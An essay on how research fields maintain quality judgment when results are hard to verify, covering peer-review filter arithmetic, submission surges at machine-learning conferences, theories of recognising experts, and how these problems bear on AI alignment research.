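# How a research field keeps its quality judgment when results are hard to verify

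## Checking, judging and excluding research

Quality control in research means deciding which results a field should rely on. Referees, editors, grant panels and hiring committees all do this, and so does every reader who decides to believe a paper or skip it. Many of these decisions are made long before anyone knows whether a theory or method is right, as when a doctoral student chooses a theory to spend four years extending or a funder backs one laboratory's method over another's. When a result fails, the work that rests on it usually fails too. For that reason, according to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), doubts about whether published findings would replicate are also doubts about the practice of building on earlier results.

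Fields have very different ways of checking results. Mathematicians can prove theirs, but theoretical physicists sometimes work decades ahead of any experiment that could decide between their theories, and philosophers seldom have a test that both sides of a dispute would accept. Research on the safety of advanced AI includes claims of all these kinds, and the most important are among the hardest to test.

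"Quality control" covers several activities that can occur separately. Verification means settling whether a result is right by a procedure that competent people with opposing views would accept, such as a proof check or an experiment. A procedure that only a theory's supporters accept does not settle the question. Quality judgment is an expert's assessment, made where verification is missing or incomplete, that a piece of work is sound and worth building on. Exclusion means keeping bad work out of journals, grants, courses and jobs, and out of the stock of results that people rely on. Committees can, and usually must, decide what to exclude without verification. If nobody excludes a refuted result, people can keep reading it for years.

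A referee who recommends a paper is judging whether the work is correct, whether it matters, and whether it bears on the question it claims to answer. Suppose a survey finds that children in homes with many books read better. The finding may be correct and matter to schools, yet not bear on whether giving books to families would improve anyone's reading, since parents who buy books may differ in other ways. According to *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024), peer review at its best should stop methodologically flawed work, help rank the rest by novelty and impact, and give authors useful feedback; its realistic minimum is to keep out papers with obvious flaws. These aims cover correctness and importance. *Quality Control for Scientific Research* (2019) argues for treating relevance separately from reproducibility, because decision makers need particular things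 from research, such as the probability that a claim is true, and a study can replicate without supplying them.

Verification mostly shows whether a result is correct. A theorem can have a flawless proof but concern a model too simple to reveal anything about the system that prompted it. So even in fields with the best checks, experts still have to judge importance and relevance.

### How researchers check a result

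Researchers have about five ways of checking a result. A proof derives the result from premises that everyone grants. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even one, because each is a set of pairs with one left over, and the two leftovers make a pair. An experiment changes something and observes what happens, as when someone puts a new bulb in a dead lamp. Replication repeats the work from its description, as when a second cook tries a recipe in another kitchen. Practical use tests a result when people rely on it. A hiker who follows a map and arrives at the hut has some evidence that the map is good. Expert opinion relies on a specialist's judgment, as when a house buyer pays for a survey because they have to sign before any cracks might appear in the walls.

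Ways of checking research range from verification to judgment. The purest form of verification is a formal proof, written so that a computer program can check every step. Experiments involve more discretion, because physicists have to decide whether they have calibrated an instrument properly and which data belong in the analysis. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* treats justifying such decisions as the primary challenge of its subject. Replication guards against accident and fraud in the original study but repeats any flaw in the design. A slanted questionnaire gives slanted answers in a second city too. Practical use is a slow test, and it can make a false theory look true. Sailors found their way for centuries with an astronomy that put the earth at the centre. Expert opinion is itself a judgment of quality, and researchers have to measure how often experts are right.

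### Where fields exclude work

A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides whether to admit or exclude work or people. In publishing, an editor sends a manuscript to unpaid reviewers and decides based on their reports. Rejection rates range from 10% to 95% depending on the field, according to *Peer review in context*, an essay from 2002. The scale of reviewing also varies. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, a field where conference papers serve many of the purposes that journal articles serve elsewhere. Its 2026 meeting received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each, according to the official count (ICLR, 2026).

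Some limits on submissions now apply before review. For 2027, ICLR allows each person at most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer, after about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author. Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, had capped how many papers a person may submit.

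Funders reject research before it is done. Applicants typically spend weeks or months on a proposal, and *Peer review of health research funding proposals* puts the time spent reviewing for individual research councils at hundreds of years annually. Mistaken rejections are hard to find afterwards because there is seldom a study to inspect. Hiring committees exclude people, and with them the work those people would have done. They rely heavily on journals' decisions. According to *Peer review in context*, a paper outside the peer-reviewed journals mostly counts for nothing in a researcher's career, so an error by two referees can also affect who is hired.

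Nobody is officially in charge of the attention gate. Readers have limited time, and a paper without readers has no influence, however good it is. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how readers ration that time. Each author has a reputation, defined as the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore the paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. Using a correct result brings a value V, and using an incorrect one does damage D. Checking is better than ignoring when reputation times V exceeds the effort of checking, and better than trusting when the chance of error times D exceeds that effort. Readers therefore check only papers by authors with intermediate reputations, ignoring those by authors with lower reputations and trusting those by authors with higher ones.

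If V is 1, D is 2 and the checking cost is 0.2, readers ignore authors whose reputation is below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check everyone in between. At a checking cost of 0.5, they check only authors between 0.5 and 0.75. At two-thirds, they stop checking and decide what to use by reputation alone. The checking cost rises in the model because AI makes papers easier to write while readers' time stays fixed, so more papers compete for each hour of checking. If AI reduced the work of checking faster than the work of writing, readers would check a wider range of authors again. Readers in Kuhle's model know exactly how reliable each author is, but real reputations are guesses, so a field that relies on them may be trusting the wrong people.

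Gatekeepers can accept bad work or reject good work. Bad work that is accepted is at least available to readers, and anyone who checks it may find the mistake. In *Above a Swamp*, Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia model scientists for whom criticising other people's work takes effort, just as producing new findings does. Some low-quality science survives in every equilibrium of their basic model, and a field with no detected bad work may be one where nobody is checking. Wrongful rejections are harder to detect. *Emerging trends in peer review* recounts that reviewers at first turned down many of the papers that later won their authors Nobel prizes, but those mistakes came to light because the authors persisted.

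### Alignment research and fuzzy tasks

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it looks like ordinary computer science, in which someone trains a model, runs a test and reports a score. But people want it to show that a highly capable system will behave well when it has the opportunity to do serious harm, and developers cannot safely test this by giving it the opportunity. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for properties that nobody can measure directly, such as a score on a test of honesty or a signal from inside the model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that somebody then has to judge how relevant the proxy result is to the system's actual alignment. An accurate honesty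 score can still leave that question open, so judging relevance matters more here than in most fields.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Nearly everyone can recognize a photograph of a bus, for example, though few people could write down exactly what makes it one. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed, so a second opinion from someone with the same blind spot adds little. Some fuzzy tasks become easier to judge over time. Griffin (2026) observes in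 *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that it is hard to judge in advance whether a research idea will make AI systems more capable, but a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores, whereas alignment may offer no comparably safe feedback.

### The arithmetic of a filter

As in medical screening, the results of selecting research by judgment depend on what is submitted as well as on the reviewers' skill. If a field receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are good, and its reviewers accept 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones, they will accept 160 good papers and 160 of the 800 bad ones. Only half of the accepted papers are good, even though the reviewers judged 80% of the submissions correctly.

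The odds that an accepted paper is good equal the odds among submissions multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for good papers to the rate for bad ones. Here there is 1 good submission for every 4 bad ones, and reviewers accept 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. An accepted paper is therefore equally likely to be good or bad. The same calculation applies when submissions grow.

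| Submissions | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Good share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 good, 800 bad | 160 (80%) | 160 (20%) | 50% |
| 200 good, 8,000 bad | 160 (80%) | 1,600 (20%) | 9% |
| 200 good, 8,000 bad | 160 (80%) | 160 (2%) | 50% |
| 2,000 good, 8,000 bad | 1,600 (80%) | 1,600 (20%) | 50% |
| 2,000 good, 8,000 bad | 1,600 (80%) | 3,200 (40%) | 33% |

If bad submissions rise tenfold and good ones stay the same, the share of published papers that are good falls from half to about 9%, even though reviewers are as accurate as before. To bring it back to half, reviewers would have to cut the share of bad papers they accept from 20% to 2% without rejecting any more good ones.

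Reviewers can let through fewer bad papers by being stricter, but they will also reject more good ones. Suppose a field receives 200 good papers and about 8,000 bad ones, and the scores reviewers give to the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If one cutoff accepts 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad, a cutoff that accepts only 2% of the bad will accept about 36% of the good, and about 31% of the accepted papers will be good. Raising the cutoff until half of the accepted papers are good would mean accepting only about 35 of the 200 good ones. To have a clean literature and still keep most of its good work, a field in this position needs reviewers who are better at telling good papers from bad.

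If good and bad submissions both increase tenfold and reviewers judge them as accurately as before, half of published papers are still good. But reviewers now have 10,000 papers to read, and if they rush and accept 40% of the bad ones, the share of published papers that are good falls to a third, even though submissions are no worse on average.

Machine learning is growing at something like this pace. NeurIPS, another of the field's large conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). ICLR's 2027 meeting looks set to draw more than 60,000, about three times its 2026 total. Assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that each new NeurIPS submission takes six hours of expert time and that the 2026 round took about 184,000 hours. These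 counts show the pressure on reviewers, but not which row of the table a conference is in, since that depends on the mix of good and bad submissions.

Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model of NeurIPS to experiments in which two committees judged the same papers. In the model, a paper from the bottom half of submissions is accepted only 5% of the time, yet about one in ten accepted papers comes from that half because it contains so many papers. The model defines quality as whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. A taste that all reviewers share therefore counts as quality, and the model cannot be used to detect a mistake that the whole field agrees on.

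The number of papers a conference accepts also matters. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, warn that leading AI conferences keep their acceptance rates roughly stable as submissions grow, and that fully automated research agents make this practice a weakness. The imaginary field above accepts 320 of 1,000 papers, or 32%. If it kept that rate after bad submissions rose tenfold, it would accept 2,624 papers, but only 200 good ones would be available. Even if reviewers found all 200, more than nine-tenths of the accepted papers would be bad.

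Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model researchers who know roughly how good their work is and submit to an elite journal only when the chance of acceptance justifies the burden of submitting. If publication there is worth five times that burden, a researcher submits whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds one in five. Accurate reviewing therefore discourages researchers from submitting weak papers, so much of the screening happens before review begins.

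The same mechanism can work in reverse. When submissions outstrip the supply of good reviewers, editors turn to less qualified people or give the usual reviewers more work, and the reviews become noisier. Weak papers are then more likely to be accepted, so more authors submit them and the load rises again. Even a single surge takes longer to subside, because the noisy reviews it causes attract further submissions. The number of bad submissions and the rate of false acceptance in the table therefore increase each other, and a field can't fix them one at a time.

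Some growth may still help. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which journal quality rises with submissions up to a saturation point, then falls. One would expect this if editors choose better when they have more submissions to choose from, as long as reviewers can keep up.

### Strong links and weak links

How much a falling share of good work matters depends on how much harm bad work does once it enters the field. Adam Mastroianni, then a researcher at Columbia Business School, distinguished weak-link problems from strong-link problems, and Daily Nous' *What's So Bad About "Bad" Philosophy?* took up the distinction for philosophers. In a weak-link problem, overall quality depends on the worst items. Food safety is an example, because one poisonous jar matters more than any number of delicious ones, so inspection is worthwhile.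 In a strong-link problem, overall quality depends on the best items, as in music, where listeners play what they like and bad songs hardly affect them. Mastroianni holds that science is a strong-link problem, since better theories last and worse ones eventually drop out. If he is right, peer review, which by his figure takes about 15,000 years of effort annually, addresses the wrong problem. It stops some bad work, but it also hinders the novel and risky work on which a strong-link field depends.

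On this view, a strong-link field should watch how many good papers it rejects, and a weak-link field how many bad papers it accepts, rather than the share of accepted papers that are good. When bad submissions to the imaginary field rose tenfold, its reviewers still accepted the same 160 good papers and rejected the same 40, but the number of bad papers they accepted rose from 160 to 1,600.

Some philosophers who replied on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession, were not persuaded. Sydney Penner suggested that bad philosophy may be a kind of pollution that makes good work harder to recognise. The filter gives a rough estimate of this effect. Someone picking accepted papers at random reads two, on average, to find a good one before the flood, and eleven after it. The comparison with music also understates the problem in research, because a listener can skip a bad song within seconds,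 while a reader may need days to discover that a proof or a data analysis is wrong.

An anonymous graduate student described a custom that makes bad philosophy hard to ignore. Referees expect a new article to engage with what has already been published on its topic, so authors spend pages carefully refuting weak views. The student recognized that gatekeeping is therefore partly to blame. Strict standards can help turn a discipline into a weak-link field, which then seems to need those standards. The student did not claim to know whether relaxing them would do more good than harm.

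Barry Lam thought the harm from bad research varied by subject. In his view, bad physics or chemistry would mostly go unused, but bad medicine and nutrition science reach people who treat themselves with it. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking a vaccine to autism is the notorious example, and good research in other papers did not make up for the harm it did. This objection seems the most damaging to Mastroianni's general claim, and it suggests a better distinction than the one between subjects. Bad work does the most harm where people act on it before anyone has checked it and cannot easily undo what they did. In alignment research, the search for new methods can tolerate many failures for the sake of one success, but assessments of whether a particular system is safe to deploy cannot. As Bowkis and colleagues stress, a single overoptimistic assessment could put a misaligned AI into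 service before anyone notices the error.

Siddharth Muthukrishnan doubted that the distinction has much to do with gatekeeping. Even if music is a strong-link problem, conservatories, record producers and concert promoters often turn people away because studio hours and concert dates are scarce. Academic posts and grant money are scarce too, so a philosophy department with one vacancy and 200 applicants will reject 199 of them, whatever its members believe about the harm bad philosophy does.

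## How a field recognises its experts

A philosophy department choosing among 200 applicants asks philosophers which of them are good, since it has nobody better to ask. Those philosophers have their posts because an earlier committee thought well of their work, and the members of that committee got theirs in the same way. If a field can verify its results, mistakes in this chain eventually show. If it cannot, the chain leads to an uncomfortable argument:

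1. Where nobody can verify a result, experts judge its quality.
2. People count as experts because their work is good, or because established experts trained and certified them.
3. Picking out today's experts therefore takes earlier experts, whom somebody had to pick out in the same way.
4. Unless some judgment in this chain has to answer to an outside check, the field will pass its own tests whether its first judgments were right or wrong.

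A field can certify its own experts and still be wrong. A guild of astrologers could examine its apprentices, fail the careless ones and argue fiercely about how to read a chart. Its best members would know far more astrology than its worst, but none of this would be evidence that the planets influence anyone's life. The example doesn't show that any particular field is wrong, because a field whose founders judged well would look much the same from inside.

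A field can drift even when everyone in it is honest. For example, one of two schools of thought might hold 60% of the posts. Each vacancy attracts one candidate from each school, and three members of the field, drawn at random, choose between them, each sincerely preferring the kind of work they do themselves. Whether or not the larger school is right, it has at least two of the three seats, and so wins the vacancy, about 65% of the time. Once these hires have replaced the whole field, it wins 72% of vacancies, and in the next three generations 80%, 90% and 97%.

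### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

The second premise is the easiest to attack, since people also recognise experts by other signs. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can tell which of two disagreeing specialists to trust. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, so Goldman considered five kinds of evidence they might use instead: the specialists' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and past success. He had people such as jurors in mind, but a funder or a dean is often no better able to judge.

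A novice listening to a debate usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, but can notice when one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as some evidence of greater expertise, though a well-coached witness can also seem quick and fluent. The evidence is weaker in a field without verification, because a theory vague enough to fit anything can answer every objection. A debate between two astrologers, for example, might show which is the better astrologer without showing whether astrology is true.

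Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose a specialist accepts 80% of the true claims in their field and 20% of the false ones. Learning that they accept a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four, so a claim that started at even odds is now at 4 to 1. If a second specialist with the same record accepts it independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second specialist merely repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the second would have agreed whether or not the claim was true.

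For cases in between, Goldman's analysis compares the chance that the second person agrees with the first when the first is right and the chance that they agree when the first is wrong. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds that the first person is right. If the chances are 90% and 60%, the factor is 1.5. If both are 40%, the factor is 1, and agreement adds no evidence even though the second person often disagrees with the first. The factor is also 1 for devoted followers who would agree with a guru whether he was right or wrong, so a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own opinion.

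In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Coady thinks the formal argument for that principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could add something, for example, if a hundred of them compared several teachers and chose the same one, because their choice would be evidence about the teacher. But that evidence is only as good as their ability to recognise expertise, which is the ability in question.

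Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that the examiners regard as fundamental. A doctorate is therefore good evidence that someone has learned what the field teaches. In a field without verification, however, more doctorates will not settle whether those teachings are true.

Evidence of interest or bias is often easier for outsiders to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Such evidence helps a novice who can compare an interested expert with a disinterested one, but it helps much less when a whole discipline shares the interest. As Goldman points out, researchers competing with neighbouring fields for money may habitually overstate their evidence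 to outsiders, and then a second opinion from the same field will have the same slant.

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become one that anyone can assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right, or a mechanic who repeatedly gets dead cars to start, demonstrates expertise to people outside the field.

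Once a few experts have proved themselves in this way, a novice can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. Credentials and consensus then become much better evidence, because they depend on a record that outsiders could check. A field whose predictions are never tested has no such track record, so it lacks the one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence that supports the others.

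### Cognitive islands

Outsiders can sometimes judge a field's experts by the success of another field that relies on them. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain "obvious" if ordinary adults can see whether its experts succeed, as they can with axe throwing, and "subtle" if they cannot. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust particle physicists. A subtle domain with no such link is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples, and philosophy a possible one.

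Isolation is a matter of degree. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks every academic discipline is at least subtle. A dean can't judge job candidates in other fields and has to rely on the department, whose members often count a candidate's peer-reviewed publications, which leaves the judgment to specialists in a subfield. Millgram also points to high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Outsiders could in principle have checked what the bankers were doing, but this was so hard that for a time finance behaved much like an island. Nguyen calls such a domain a cognitive swamp.

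Experts can still be useful in a field where it takes expertise to recognise them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that nobody can make use of moral experts, because non-experts cannot identify them and experts do not need them. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice fall between the two. They may find that a friend takes moments to reach conclusions that take them a month, or that an adviser keeps producing arguments that, on reflection, are better than their own. Agreement shows that the other person is competent, and that person's speed or stronger arguments can show that they have more expertise.

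According to Nguyen, an island cannot have a "public license", a way of ranking experts that people on both sides of a dispute accept. The philosopher Sarah McGrath observed that there is no equivalent of an eye test for moral vision. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists to trust. So although individuals can learn from experts on an island, a committee divided between two schools can't call in an expert to settle which school does better work.

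Using one's own beliefs to choose the experts who will check them helps a fairly competent person improve but makes a badly mistaken person worse. Nguyen calls the harmful case a runaway echo chamber, and it threatens people who have no independent way of finding out that they have failed. For example, a doctoral student with a slightly wrong idea of good work might pick a supervisor who shares it, learn to apply it more strictly, gain confidence from the supervisor's praise and later select students on the same basis. This can happen even when everyone involved is conscientious. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen uses "echo chamber" for a more hostile group, whose members actively exclude and discredit outside voices.

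Being more open-minded may not help. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everyone influence them, without screening anyone for reliability. This worked well only when confident people in the model were more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

### When experience produces skill

Confidence is a poor guide outside computer models too. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions quickly and usually considered only one option. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain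 why professional intuition was so bad in one case and so good in the other.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions because its rules never change and bad moves lose games, though a master may need 10,000 hours of practice. Firefighting can meet them too, since there are usually signs that a burning building is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires.

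Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. The nurses' intuitions deserved trust before anyone could explain them, because it soon became clear from a baby's visible condition whether it was infected.

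Stock picking fails the first condition because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail it too. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made many of his predictions come true. Academic hiring can work similarly. A committee gives a candidate it thinks promising a salary, students and time to write, and the candidate's later success then seems to confirm the committee's judgment. Rejected candidates have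 no comparable chance to prove it wrong.

Researchers soon learn whether code runs, whether an instrument gives stable readings and whether referees like a paper. They may wait decades to learn whether a theory is true, or never find out. They can become truly skilled at predicting what referees will accept, and could easily mistake this for skill at recognising the truth. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven expertise "fractionated" and think it is normal. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

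A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, found genuine expertise among physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. This unevenness matters for gatekeepers in particular, because a department full of excellent physicists may have no special talent for choosing whom to hire.

Mizrahi is more pessimistic, arguing in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts share much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgments are not significantly more likely to be true. The nurses and fire commanders make this hard to accept as a general rule. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Mizrahi's warning applies best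 where those conditions are missing, as they are in much of the research that nobody can verify.

Klein and others who study skilled professionals often identify experts by asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this method if the colleagues agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects objective success. Firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under another captain can compare burned buildings. Philosophers who agree that a colleague is outstanding meet the first requirement, but it is much less clear what evidence would meet the second.

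### Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a more optimistic account of how experts hold one another to a standard. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he noted that no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but each can judge some of the work next to their own. A crystallographer can assess some chemistry, a chemist some biochemistry and a biochemist some medicine. Scientists whose expertise overlaps come to agree on what good work is. This agreement spreads from one specialty to the next, until astronomers and medical researchers share a standard even though they cannot follow each other's papers. Each scientist, in Polanyi's words, "endorses the others' opinion at second hand".

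The standard for judging a contribution combines plausibility, scientific value and originality. The first two criteria encourage conformity and the third encourages dissent, and Polanyi thought science needed this tension. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. If true, the result would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but they did not believe it or think it worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

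Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress original work for a time. He accepted this risk in order to keep out cranks. In places without a sound scientific opinion, he wrote, people built reputations on commonplace achievements or empty boasts, politics and business interfered with appointments, and journals printed so much trash that they became unreadable.

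Polanyi defended orthodoxy because he believed that science teaches its accepted views so that novices can eventually make their own contact with reality, which gives them independent grounds for rejecting some of what they learned. A young physicist can often make that contact by running an experiment. In a field without verification, a novice who doubts the orthodoxy has mainly arguments to offer, and the people who taught the orthodoxy judge those arguments.

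Goldman's and Nguyen's arguments suggest that Polanyi's mechanism could fail when a cluster of specialists assess one another's work but nobody from a neighbouring field does. The specialists may have their own journals, vocabulary and doctoral programmes, and their neighbours may have stopped reading their work or may defer to them out of courtesy. Agreement still passes from member to member, and the specialists may be stricter with one another than scientists elsewhere. But if their standard is wrong, no neighbour with a better one will tell them.

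Overlap can also fail when neighbouring specialists exist but do not assess the work themselves. If a paper has a serious flaw and each of three specialists has an even chance of spotting it, all three will miss it about one time in eight if they read the paper independently. If the second and third adopt the first one's opinion, all three will miss it half the time. Second-hand endorsement lets a standard spread across science with little effort, but someone still has to judge the work first-hand. Independent reading may not help if all three specialists learned the same faulty statistics.

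### The median researcher

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, thinks the last of these problems is common. In his view, researchers of roughly median ability, rather than the best ones, mostly decide which ideas spread in a field. He calls this the median researcher problem. If most members of a field understand statistics badly, papers with bad statistics will do well there, even though the best researchers can see the flaws.

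Wentworth's main evidence is the replication crisis, in which many published findings, notably in psychology, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Critics had warned about poor statistical practices long before, but the practices did not change, so evidently some people saw the problem and failed to persuade the rest. Wentworth also claims that students in the fields that replicated badly have a lower average IQ than students in the fields that replicated well, by about one standard deviation (15 points) or more, but he cites no source for the gap. One reader offered a simpler explanation for the poor replication, which is that some subjects are harder to study because their data are noisy.

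Researchers may have ignored the warnings because of their incentives rather than out of ignorance. Another reader remembered a researcher who said before the crisis that their own work, like most of the field's, was unsound, but that this was how the game was played. A statistics course would not have changed that researcher's behaviour, though different rewards from journals and employers might have. If ignorance was the main cause, better training should improve a field's papers even when the rewards stay the same. Wentworth's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

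Several readers also doubted that median researchers have so much power, since laboratory heads can forbid bad practices and a few big names have disproportionate influence. Wentworth answered that people ignore a big name who promotes something the median researcher does not understand, and that popular ideas determine who becomes a big name much more than big names determine which ideas become popular. One commenter suggested a plausible compromise in which leading figures set a field's theories and standard methods, while median ability matters most in supporting skills such as statistics, about which the leaders may have nothing to say.

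The claim also assumes that median researchers cannot recognise better ones, or do not follow them. In engineering, the best people build things that visibly work better, so others can often recognise and copy them. Wentworth's problem should therefore be worst in fields like Nguyen's islands, where only the most able researchers can tell which work is better.

Wentworth concluded from his claim that a small community of unusually able and well-informed people can outperform a whole field, and that the field will mostly fail to notice. He gave the online forum where he was writing as an example. One reader said that stories about one's own group being smarter than everyone else are usually self-serving, and that Wentworth's description of such a community fitted much of academia, which is harder to enter than a blog.

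The conclusion is also hard to test from inside such a community. Outsiders would ignore the community whether its work was too good for them to appreciate or just bad, so its members learn nothing from being ignored. Unless they produce something that outsiders can check, they are the kind of isolated cluster in which Polanyi's mechanism fails. Another reader thought failed replications were encouraging in one way, because a field can have them only if it has made claims that could fail, and was worried instead about fields that could never have a replication crisis.

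### When outsiders doubt a whole field

University leaders fund research they cannot judge, and they sometimes hear that a whole discipline has gone wrong. In August 2025 the chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University asked the philosopher Paul Boghossian to examine complaints that political commitments were distorting scholarship in the humanities and related social sciences. He assembled a committee of ten scholars, who studied six disciplines. In *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities and the Humanistic Social Sciences*, Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues (2026) rejected the strongest form of the complaint. They found serious scholarship in every discipline, but also some politicised standards in each. Anthropology was the most extreme case, history was mixed, and philosophy's problems were largely confined to one subfield.

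Boghossian and colleagues start from what they call a norm of deference, under which administrators who are not experts in a discipline must defer to those who are when assessing its scholarship, as they do in decisions about degrees, appointments and tenure. But if a department of astronomy turns into a department of astrology, the university will at some point have to object, and it can ask astronomers elsewhere to review the department. If the whole field turns into astrology, there are no such reviewers, and administrators will need advice from dissenting members of the discipline and from neighbouring disciplines with better standards.

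Boghossian and colleagues concede that finding these advisers is itself "a matter of substantive judgment". Every discipline has dissenters, some of whom are cranks, and an administrator who could reliably tell which dissenters to trust would have little need for the advice. Neighbouring disciplines are a better place to start if they have some record that outsiders can check, since that restores the kind of link that isolated fields lack. But they may compete with the discipline for posts and money, or dismiss its methods because those methods differ from their own.

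The difficulty is greatest when a discipline treats a question as settled. A physics journal is right to reject plans for a perpetual motion machine without reading them, and Boghossian and colleagues accept that every serious discipline closes some questions in this way. But they argue that the humanities have sometimes treated open political questions as settled, which makes dissent look like ordinary bad scholarship. The physics journal and the politicised discipline follow the same procedure, so an outsider can't tell them apart without knowing whether the question is really settled.

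The American Anthropological Association cancelled a panel in 2023 on the relevance of biological sex to anthropology, partly because it might harm attendees. Fuentes, Clancy and Nelson, in a letter supporting the decision, wrote that overprescribing a biological binary ignores the evidence. Boghossian and colleagues think the association suppressed a legitimate debate. Both sides appeal to evidence, and a university chancellor who wants to know which is right has to decide which scholars to believe.

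The committee did not measure how common such cases are. Boghossian and colleagues say their examples only illustrate the problem, and that most of their conclusions about its extent lack the quantitative support a peer-reviewed study would need. Anyone searching a large discipline for bad episodes will find some, so a list of them cannot show whether they are typical. They add that nothing they found justifies a university in doing more at first than commissioning a close study of the department in question by broad-minded experts from inside and outside the discipline.

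Goldman's tests also apply to the committee. Its members are distinguished, but the chair selected them, and the chancellors who commissioned the work had already expressed concern about the complaints. Four of the ten hold professorships in philosophy, a discipline the committee criticised only lightly and whose dominant analytic school has faced accusations of favouring its own. The only anthropologist is a biological anthropologist, while several of the statements the committee criticises concern cultural anthropology. None of this makes the findings wrong. They are roughly what one would expect if philosophy is in better shape, but also if scholars are more lenient towards standards they share.

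One of the committee's examples could be checked more firmly because it concerned a database that other people could examine. A widely reported 2023 study claimed that women hunt in 79% of foraging societies, against a broad consensus that men do nearly all the hunting. Fifteen specialists on hunter-gatherers reanalysed the data and, according to Boghossian and colleagues, found grave errors of method. The committee treats the study's publication as a sign of politicised standards, but specialists published a correction the following year. Outsiders who doubt a field can look for similarly checkable claims and see how its members deal with them before trying to judge its theories.

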